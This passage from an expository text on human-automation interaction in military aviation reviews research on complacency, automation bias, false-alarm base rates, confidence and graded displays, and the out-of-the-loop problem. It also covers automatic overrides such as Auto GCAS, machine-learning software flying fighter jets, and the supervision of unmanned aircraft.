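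Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Twenty-four people did much the same flight task as in the later experiments on adaptive allocation, and had to catch the engine faults that the automatic system missed. The system handled a constant 87.5% of the faults for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For a further group, its reliability switched between these two values every ten minutes.

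People whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. Surprisingly, people with a constantly poor system did no better than those with a constantly good one, so the variation seems to have kept people alert more than the number of failures did. In a second experiment, participants had only the engine system to watch and caught nearly all of its failures. Complacency in this task therefore depended a lot on having other work to do, as a pilot in a fast jet always has.

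Giving the pilot a task back for a while is a better way to keep him alert than making the computer unreliable from time to time, which nobody would do deliberately. In the 1996 experiment on adaptive allocation, people monitored the automation better after they had temporarily taken the task back.

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". They argued that missing a fault does not prove that someone monitored too little. If an instrument rarely shows anything wrong and other tasks are more urgent, a sensible person looks at it rarely and will sometimes miss something. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person ought to have looked. This is a fair argument against blaming the pilot, but the missed fault is just as dangerous, so a designer still has to plan for a pilot who divides his attention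 sensibly and misses it.

Automation bias is easier to demonstrate because the experimenter can make the computer wrong and leave the correct information in plain view. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) did this with 80 students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* The students flew a simple simulated mission with gauges that were always accurate, and half also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer did not report an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, its users followed it about 65% of the time.

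Professional pilots made similar errors. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes 25 airline pilots who flew a simulator whose automation occasionally failed to carry out an instruction properly. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures. Later, a message reported an engine fire while every other engine indication was normal. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although they had earlier said that a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

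The false memories are a serious problem for any scheme that relies on the pilot's consent, because a pilot may believe he checked a recommendation when he only accepted it. The researchers also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But this finding comes from comparing different kinds of people, so it does not show that an airline or air force could produce the same habit by telling pilots they are responsible.

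Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, proposes a reason why experienced pilots are vulnerable. A pilot looking at a runway can judge the approach intuitively from many imprecise cues, and small errors in reading them usually produce small errors in flying. Electronic information is precise but has to be consistent, and intuition is poor at finding the one setting that does not fit. In January 1992, for example, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had instead set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, shown as "33", because the autopilot was in a different mode. A pilot would have to check "33" against the mode to see that it was wrong.

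Checking also takes time. In automatic mode, operators of the American Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues consider this too short to sort out false radar targets and confirm whether an aircraft was friendly. An operator with so little time may have no practical choice but to trust the computer.

### Wrong advice about ice

Aircraft icing is an unusually clear test of the effects of bad advice because the right response to one kind of icing stall makes the other kind worse. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the ice is on the wings, but pull back, reduce power and raise the flaps if it is on the tailplane.

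*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no computer advice, nine had a status display that showed the computer's estimate of where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

The status and command displays both helped pilots handle icing when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display. Performance suffered particularly with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the advice could be assumed to be perfectly reliable.

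*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) supports this conclusion with a different task. Participants matched artillery units to targets, using aids that were right either 60% or 80% of the time. With the more reliable aids, wrong recommendations reduced decision accuracy more than errors in an aid that only organised the information. People probably relied more on the aids that were right more often, so each mistake did more damage.

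In the Cognitive Cockpit, "Option beam right" is a command. A status message might be "Missile radar, ahead", leaving the pilot to work out the turn. When he has several minutes to choose a route, the evidence favours giving him information and letting him draw the conclusion. He probably can't do that with six seconds to impact, and a command that is usually right will be better than accurate information he has no time to use. None of the icing pilots had so little time, so a separate test is needed before extending the preference for status displays to missile warnings.

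### How reliable does advice have to be?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable a system that detects or diagnoses problems must be to help its users. They took 35 results from 20 studies and plotted each system's effect on performance against its reliability. On average, the systems helped when they were more than about 70% reliable, and below that people did worse than with no automation. Reliability mattered more when people had a lot to do, presumably because they then depended more on the automation.

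A designer should treat 70% as a warning sign, not a pass mark. It is an average over different laboratory tasks and does not reflect whether a mistake wastes a second or destroys an aircraft. People could in principle have ignored the unreliable systems and done as well as they did without them. They did worse, which shows how hard it is to ignore a source of advice that is available and sometimes right.

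There is a further difficulty with the word "reliability", which is easiest to see with a rare event. Suppose a system checks repeatedly for missile launches. It has a hit rate of 95%, so it gives a warning in 95% of the checks when there is a launch. It has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it also gives a warning in 5% of the checks when there is none. If there is a launch in 2% of checks, 10,000 checks will on average produce these results:

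| | Launch | No launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 warnings are real, or about 28%. In symbols,

*P*(launch | warning) = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 95% accurate, since it gives the right answer in 9,500 of the 10,000 checks. A broken system that never gave a warning would be 98% accurate. The pilot mainly notices the working system's warnings, and nearly three in four of those are false. When the system gives no warning, it is right 99.9% of the time.

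Warnings from the same equipment are far more likely to be real where launches are common. If there is a launch in 20% of checks, about 83% of the warnings are real. It would therefore make sense to present the same warning more strongly over a defended target than on a quiet stretch of the route home. The Cognitive Cockpit already had the threat and mission-plan information needed to do this.

An engineer can also make the system warn less readily. If it caught 80% of launches and gave false alarms in 1% of empty checks, about 62% of its warnings would be real, but it would miss 40 launches instead of 10. The engineer could instead require two sensors to agree. If each had the original rates and their errors were independent, about 88% of the joint warnings would be real, but they would miss about 20 launches. In practice, the same reflection or decoy may cause both sensors to err, which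 makes the improvement smaller.

Whether false alarms or missed events do more harm depends on how people adapt to them. Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is responding when a warning sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed events should mainly reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, with 32 students who tracked a target while an automatic aid monitored gauges. Misses affected only reliance, as predicted, but false alarms reduced both and hurt performance more overall. The students seem to have concluded that an aid that kept sounding for no reason was generally bad.

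Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995) that most people match the share of alarms they respond to, roughly, to the share that are true. A pilot who did this with the missile warning would respond to 28% of its alarms. If he chose them at random, he would act on only about 53 of the 190 real ones. Matching makes little sense when a missed missile can kill him and a glance takes a second.

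Frequent false alarms do not always make professionals less responsive to warnings. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined about 500 real warnings, from five American air traffic control centres, that aircraft were getting too close together. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alarms were no more likely to ignore warnings or respond late. They could see the aircraft on radar and had often noticed the problem before the warning sounded. A pilot may also tolerate false alarms if he can quickly check them against something he trusts, which is much easier for a low-altitude warning than for a warning of a missile behind him.

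### Advice from an AI system

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants in a simulated drone mission judged whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. They then heard a robot's opinion and could change their minds before deciding whether to fire. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially as a result. They were also more confident when it agreed.

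The participants were not trained drone operators and could not check the images. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they are unsure and have only a machine to consult. Its result does not depend on how good AI was in 2024, because the robot's advice contained no information.

Knowing a little about AI may make people more trusting of it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. People with some knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If pilots follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to an AI assistant could be worse than none, and training should include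 examples of the assistant's mistakes.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested such training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, some students saw the computer make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the computer gave a wrong diagnosis after training, five of the 24 followed it, and seeing mistakes during training had not clearly prevented this.

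### Showing the computer's doubts

Another approach is to show the pilot the computer's confidence in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, again using the icing problem, with 30 instructor pilots. Half knew only the computer's overall reliability. The other half also saw the computer's confidence in its current diagnosis as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

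This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because it comes from pilots handling a dangerous problem under time pressure. But the display can help only if the computer's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right. If the computer's calculation left out how rare missile launches are, it might show 95% confidence in warnings that were real only 28% of the time, and the display would then make the pilot's trust less accurate.

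A graded alarm shows roughly how confident the system is, and might have separate signals for a possible, a probable and a nearly certain threat. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* that such signals could help people divide their attention between tasks and make better decisions, without noticeably adding to their workload. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004) compared graded and single-stage collision warnings in a driving simulator (*Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*). Drivers with graded warnings kept a larger safety margin, made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary alarms and trusted the system more.

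The Cognitive Cockpit's five steps are graded too, but mainly by how urgently the pilot needs to know something. Urgency and confidence often differ. The computer may assign a 100% probability that the pilot should drop his empty tanks in the next few minutes, but only a 30% probability that a missile is five seconds away. If one scale of strength expresses both, a moderate signal could mean either a definite problem that can wait or a possible problem that needs immediate action. A better design would use the strength of the signal to show urgency and show confidence another way, such as by adding the word "possible" to a spoken warning.

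Explanations have a more mixed record. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a group of unmanned vehicles. A computer recommended a first and a second plan for each mission, but its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked some of the operator's information. Operators chose better when the computer also showed its reasoning, and better still when it added its predictions and uncertainty. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. They could use the computer's explanations because they had the information it lacked.

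Explanations of an AI's advice help people much less when they cannot judge the answer themselves. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people online decisions ranging from easy to very hard. Explaining which features had led to the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy. The benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may have increased over-reliance. This is discouraging for pilots, who need advice most when they do not know the answer. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from several fields and also warn that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple.

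### Letting the pilot plan first

Pilots' use of advice also depends on whether they receive it before or after they have worked on the problem themselves. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a study of 30 airline pilots changing their routes to avoid bad weather. In one version of the software, the pilots sketched routes and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. In others, the computer could suggest routes itself. Pilots who received a suggestion early explored fewer alternatives, and when the computer's model of the weather was inadequate, they were more likely to accept a poor route. Once they had seen a plausible route, they tended to interpret the evidence in its favour.

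A critiquing system avoids this by letting the person decide first and commenting only if it finds a problem. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) tested one with 32 hospital laboratory staff who were identifying antibodies in blood (*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*). The half who used it made no misdiagnoses in the cases it was designed to handle, while the others made a considerable number. The German assistant CASSY similarly warned crews of their errors.

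But a critique comes late, and a pilot who has already turned towards a missile zone can't recover the lost time and fuel as easily as a laboratory worker can repeat a test. He also has to produce a plan before the computer can criticise it, so critiquing saves him little work when he is overloaded. Critiquing is better suited to planning before the flight, when the computer could, for example, point out that a PACT contract allows the last of the chaff to be released before the aircraft reaches a second missile zone.

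In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested a compromise with 32 professional pilots, who had to decide whether and where to divert a simulated flight. Some versions of the AI system recommended airports when a problem arose. Others gave continuous support, keeping the pilots informed throughout the flight about nearby airports and their limitations. Continuous support helped the pilots reason forward from the situation and consider things the system did not know about. They decided faster when continuous support was combined with recommendations, although a recommendation could also interrupt their reasoning. For a combat pilot with a fuel leak, continuous support would mean knowing before the leak began which airfields were within reach and which routes crossed missile zones. If the computer then recommended route A, he could compare it with what he already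 knew.

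## Taking control back, and letting the computer override the pilot

A pilot who concludes that the computer is wrong still has to take the task back. The pilot in the Cognitive Cockpit story did so five seconds before a missile arrived, but he had been flying by hand and had just acknowledged the warning. A pilot who has left a task to the computer for half an hour is likely to find this harder. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. When automation fails, people who have been supervising it often take over more slowly or less well than people who were doing the task themselves.

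The computer may also have to take control from a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. To do so, it needs authority to act without the pilot's agreement, and pilots were reluctant to give it that authority.

### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

Taking a task back can fail at any of four steps: the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the computer has been doing, decide to step in, and then do the task.

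Noticing a problem is harder for someone who is only watching, and he may not know it. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports an experiment at Macquarie University in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving, and overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. PACT could make this worse at level 5, because the pilot gets no prompt if the computer does not detect its own fault.

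Once he has noticed, the pilot has to understand the state of both the automation and the aircraft. Mode confusion occurs when he believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another, as probably happened in the Airbus crash near Strasbourg. This can easily happen in modern cockpits. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote an FAA working group on airlines that had taught their pilots a fixed ranking of automation levels. Several abandoned it because pilots can select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features separately, in combinations that don't form a simple scale.

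PACT has a similar problem. Five tasks, each set to one of six levels, have 7,776 possible combinations. Contracts rule out many of these, but a pilot who takes back evasive manoeuvres still has to remember whether he or the computer is now responsible for flares.

A pilot may see the problem and still not step in. Many of the airline pilots in Riley's experiments kept using automation that was failing. Automation bias may lead a pilot to accept the computer's assessment of the situation. Taking over also means dropping something else, so a pilot who is already busy may leave the task with the computer and hope it turns out well.

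The last step depends on manual skill, which fades without practice. In a talk described in the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, said that airline pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. As automation improves, the tasks left to people become rarer and more difficult. Combat pilots probably get more practice at flying by hand, but they may get very little at timing chaff if the computer always does it.

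The pilot may also take over an aircraft that is not in the condition he expects. Endsley lists a Boeing 737 that crashed on take-off at New York's LaGuardia airport in 1989. Someone had accidentally disarmed the autothrottle, and the crew could not control the aircraft with its rudder trim set wrongly.

Even when each step is short, the total delay can also be too long. A pilot who needs two seconds to notice, three to understand, one to decide and two to act needs eight seconds in all. A six-second missile countdown will end before he has finished.

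### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied the problem using a navigation task that an expert system could partly or wholly take over. After the expert system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people remember less about a situation when they only check conclusions they didn't reach themselves. If so, a better display may not be enough to keep a supervisor ready to take over.

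Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, suggested that carrying out the task also matters, because people recovered less well after the automation failed when they had no longer been doing the task themselves.

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found a similar pattern across 18 experiments, in that more automation tended to help while it worked but make things worse when it failed. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, ranges from +1, if the result rises with every increase in automation, to −1, if it falls with every increase. A value of 0 means there is no consistent direction.

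| What the experimenters measured | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens, one of the researchers, calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result was not quite statistically significant, and the other results, except the one for routine performance, were fairly weak. Tau measures only how consistent the direction is, so −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse, and a designer cannot use it to estimate how many seconds a pilot would lose.

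The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. In a cockpit, the first kind would show a map of missile zones and the second would recommend a route. The average in these experiments was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation that brought the benefits without the risk. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

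### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing simple tasks they had just learned. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and Jamieson and Skraaning point out that those four gave little support to the trade-off. One experiment with air traffic controllers showed no consistent effect on any measure. In another, with military personnel working outside their own speciality, routine performance got worse as automation increased.

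The fourth was Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots in icing conditions. It is better evidence for the trade-off than this count suggests, because the comparison included only its result for routine performance and left out the harm that wrong advice did. However, wrong advice is a somewhat different failure from automation that stops working and leaves the pilot to carry on alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning also have evidence from their own experiment with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

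Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so it would be expected to help them manage the fault. The awareness test had asked which readings were important, which an experienced operator knows anyway, rather than what the readings currently were. The crews also rated themselves as further out of the loop as automation increased.

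These objections are strong, and the first is probably decisive, because participants never lost the aid and so the experiment could not test how they would cope without it. But the objections do not make the experiment evidence for the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues themselves conclude that whether the trade-off applies to complex work remains open.

A newer experiment did make the automation fail. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the students to decide whether to act. For the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. It missed six of the 30 conflicts for both groups.

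The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the computer missed, but they did not miss significantly more of them altogether. The delay supports part of the trade-off. That part would be the important one for a fighter pilot, because an aircraft at 450 knots covers nearly 2.8 kilometres in 12 seconds. The 12.1-second figure should not be applied to a cockpit, where the people and the task are different.

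Griffiths and colleagues also found that people were less likely to deal with a missed conflict when their workload was higher than usual for them. An earlier study by the same group had found no such effect. If the new result holds, designers should be cautious about having a computer return a task to a pilot during his busiest moments, even if he has the skill to do it.

### Asking before taking a task

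How a task passes between pilot and computer also affects how well the pilot keeps up. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators, who had flown an average of about 2,600 hours. The aviators did four simple tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching warning lights. Software predicted their workload and picked the task whose automation would help most. In some sessions it suggested that the aviator hand over the task, and in others it took over the task automatically. The experimenters also varied whether a display showed what the automation was doing and why.

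The aviators understood the situation better after voluntary handovers than after forced ones. They also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less effort checking on tasks it was already doing. The explanatory display increased workload, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Voluntary handovers with the simpler display worked best, and forced handovers with the explanatory display worked worst.

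This favours PACT's level 3 as the normal way to take over a task, with explanations the pilot can call up when he wants them. But the experiment used a simplified task, and all the participants were able to respond. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the argument that forced handovers may be vital when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond.

### The "Safety Net"

British researchers had been considering that case since the late 1980s. Fast-jet pilots can become too disoriented to fly, or lose consciousness in hard turns when acceleration drains blood from the brain. Under the "Safety Net" idea, a computer would detect the problem, override the pilot temporarily, and return control when the pilot recovered.

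Taylor and colleagues describe pilots' acceptance as guarded, and say that letting the computer override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The pilots doubted that the monitoring would be reliable or that the computer's response would make tactical sense. Both concerns are reasonable. A sensor may wrongly register a pilot as unwell when he is straining against acceleration but flying perfectly. If the computer then levels the wings and climbs, it could make him an easy target for a missile battery.

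Engineers fielded parts of the idea, including automatic protection against high acceleration, limits on dangerous manoeuvres, and ground-proximity warnings. But by 2002 they still had no monitor of the pilot's condition trustworthy enough to trigger an override.

Taylor and colleagues proposed to reach the same goal through PACT. Their plan raised the levels step by step according to the pilot's condition:

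| The pilot's condition | Flight control | Ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Disoriented and unaware of it | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 3 |
| Aware of it and trying to cope | Level 2 to 3 | Level 3 to 4 |
| Aware of it but unable to overcome it | Level 3 to 4 | Level 4 |

The plan also puts loss of consciousness in the last of these groups. But at level 4 the computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action, and an unconscious pilot cannot do that. Level 4 then works like level 5, except that the computer may first wait for an objection.

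Waiting for an answer could leave too little time to recover. In Taylor and colleagues' worst case, the aircraft is 18 degrees nose-down, almost upside down, and 1,000 feet above the ground when the automatic recovery begins. At 450 knots it would lose about 230 feet a second and hit the ground in a little over four seconds. A two-second wait would use nearly half that time, and the computer still has to roll the aircraft upright before it can pull out of the dive.

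By contrast, a pilot who is conscious but disoriented can revoke the action, and may do so wrongly. If his inner ear gives him a false sense of flying level, a correct recovery will feel like a violent mistake.

A pilot who is unaware of his disorientation gets even less protection. His ground-collision system rises only to level 3, so it cannot act until he authorises it. In the story he answers the computer's prompts, but Taylor and colleagues' heading for this group includes "Not responding". They relied on stronger warnings to alert him.

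One defence of the plan is that the pilot consented on the ground, when he agreed to the contract. Taylor and colleagues do refer to "implicit or explicit pilot consent". Such consent is a good justification for an override and doesn't depend on treating an unconscious man's silence as a decision, but it supports openly assigning this one manoeuvre to level 5, with a switch for stopping it.

### Auto GCAS

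The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, works in much this way. It responds only to the aircraft's path, whatever the pilot's condition. According to Defence Blog, it protects pilots who are distracted, overloaded or unconscious without requiring any action from them, and a pilot can override it. The designers therefore avoided the problem that had held up the Safety Net, because a computer can predict a collision with the ground far more reliably than it can judge a pilot's condition.

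It also avoids the difficulty that Zenyuh and colleagues met in the 1990s, because it does not have to judge whether a recovery is beyond the pilot's abilities.

The system uses GPS to find its position and a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it scans the map around the aircraft's present and projected position and starts a recovery at the last instant. To find that instant, it continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path would clear the ground by no more than a safety margin, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up.

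A simplified calculation shows what "the last instant" means. The height lost in a recovery is roughly

*vt* sin *γ* + *r*(1 − cos *γ*), where *r* = *v*² ÷ ((*n* − 1)*g*).

Here *v* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle, *t* the time spent rolling upright, *r* the radius of the pull-out, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *n* the pull as a multiple of *g*. For example, an aircraft might dive at 30 degrees and 230 metres per second, take two seconds to roll upright, and then pull five times the force of gravity. It would lose about 230 metres in the roll and 180 in the pull-out, or 410 metres in all. The computer can wait to take control until the aircraft is a little above that height.

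Giving the pilot two seconds to object would take another 230 metres of height, so the computer would have to alert him at about 640 metres instead of acting at about 410. Fighter pilots regularly dive at the ground on purpose and pull out between those two heights, so the alert would interrupt many good attacks. If the computer waits until the last moment, a pilot who has not started to pull out is very likely not going to, but he then has no time to object.

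The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions". Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because a system that caused crashes would be worse than none, and pilots would switch off one that interfered with their flying. The ranking addresses the two objections to the Safety Net, reliability and tactical sense. It also means that the system should not intervene in doubtful cases, so the designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions.

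According to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35A version of Auto GCAS prompts the pilot when a collision is imminent, takes over temporarily if he does not respond, and then returns control. This resembles level 4, but the pilot responds to the prompt by flying the aircraft out of danger. A confused pilot cannot stop the recovery by answering "no" to a message, although he could still use the override.

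### Pilots saved, and crashes outside its reach

The Air Force had a strong reason to persist, since its F-16s flew into the ground under control in 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The aircraft may be working normally in such accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces nearly three decades of research by the company, the Air Force laboratory and NASA. Flight tests of the eventual system began in 2009 on a two-seat F-16.

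AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin published an earlier count of 10 pilots and nine aircraft. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019.

One of those saves closely matched the case the Safety Net's designers had in mind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a foreign pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The computer rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. The pilot later met the test team at Edwards Air Force Base, in a hall named after one of their pilots, Major Aaron George. George and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, had died in 2001 when their F-16 flew into the ground. The unit's commander told Air Force Reserve Command that Auto GCAS could have saved them, but their aircraft did not have it.

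A count of saves is persuasive here because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. But it omits unnecessary recoveries and crashes of aircraft that carried the system, which are also needed to judge how well the system works overall.

The Air Force laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 accidents of this type. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that such accidents cause 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. If these figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of the deaths and 25% of the losses. It would not prevent losses from engine failures, midair collisions and other causes unrelated to terrain. It also depends on GPS and a terrain map, and it cannot avoid a new mast that is missing from the map.

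Auto GCAS does less than the system Taylor and colleagues wanted, which would also have defended an incapacitated pilot against missiles and planned his route home. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. If he is still unconscious, it can only pull the aircraft away again when the next dive becomes dangerous.

Auto GCAS's narrow role has probably helped pilots to accept it. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, aviators trusted automation less when it took tasks without their permission, but it repeatedly took ordinary tasks that they were managing. Auto GCAS takes over once, for a few seconds, when the alternative is a crash. A pilot may go a whole career without feeling it act, so he has to base his trust mostly on tests and on what happened to other pilots.

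### Learned software in a crewed fighter

In recent trials the roles have been reversed, with software flying a fighter and a pilot in the cockpit to override it. The software learned its tactics by practising in simulation rather than from written rules, so a pilot cannot look up what it will do in a particular situation.

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new flight control software. Software trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, in a DARPA programme, it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots never needed to switch off the software during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights.

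Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, and Helsing, a German defence company, carried out a similar trial with the single-seat Gripen E. Helsing's software, Centaur, controlled the aircraft in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights were practice for long-range combat, where the aim is to get into a good position to fire a missile at an opponent too far away to see. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when to fire, so the pilot kept authority over the weapons.

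The X-62A result is impressive because a close dogfight leaves little room for error, but it is weaker as an estimate of how often a pilot would have to intervene. If safety pilots never intervened in 20 flights, for example, the true intervention rate could still be as high as one flight in seven, at 95% confidence. The software also changed between flights, so the early flights provide little evidence about the final version.

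Safety pilots are also unusually well placed to take control back. They expect trouble, watch for nothing else, and know which limits the software must not cross. A squadron pilot who hands over the flying to direct other aircraft or study a radar picture would have none of these advantages. To find out whether he could recover in time, experimenters would have to give him that other work and make the software fail without warning.

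## Supervising unmanned combat aircraft

A safety pilot in the X-62A can feel the aircraft begin a manoeuvre he doesn't like, and he has controls in front of him. The operator of an unmanned combat aircraft sits on the ground or in another aircraft, knows only what the drone's sensors and radio send him, and may have several drones to supervise. Software has to do most of the flying, so the operator mainly sets goals, checks progress and approves certain actions.

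### What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

A pilot notices a failing engine partly by its sound and vibration. The pilot in the Cognitive Cockpit story would have felt the second missile explode before he looked at a fuel gauge. A remote operator would learn of the same hit only if he saw a number falling on a screen. Engineers can replace some bodily cues with displays, but each new display competes for the operator's attention with the map, the camera picture and the computer's messages.

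Moving the operator out of the aircraft has some advantages too. He cannot black out in a hard turn, and acceleration cannot give him a false sense of flying level. If he works at a desk, he also sits fairly still, which makes his brain and heart signals easier to record. A fighter pilot who directs drones from his own cockpit gets none of these benefits.

Pictures and commands take time to travel between an unmanned aircraft and its operator. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture sent through it takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the operator, and a command takes as long to go back. An aircraft at 450 knots covers about 110 metres during that round trip. Processing the video adds to the delay. If the total were two seconds, the aircraft would travel about 460 metres between sending a picture and responding to the operator's command.

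In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found that people operating a remote mechanical arm with a delay moved it a little, stopped, and waited to see the result. A fast jet can't do this, so the practical solution is for onboard software to steer while the operator tells it where to go, with instructions such as "search this valley" that a two-second delay hardly affects.

A delay also shortens the time an operator has to object under action by exception. Suppose a drone notifies its operator that it will attack in five seconds unless he vetoes it. If messages take one second each way, he has three seconds to read the notice, judge it and answer.

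The link may also fail altogether. At PACT level 4, the computer treats silence as permission, so it may act even though the operator is trying to stop it. A pilot inside the aircraft rarely has this problem. Under a drone's contract, the computer should treat silence as consent only while it can confirm that the link works in both directions. Designers also have to decide what the aircraft should do without a link, and some accidents have begun with a lost link.

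### How politics and machine ability shape the sharing of decisions

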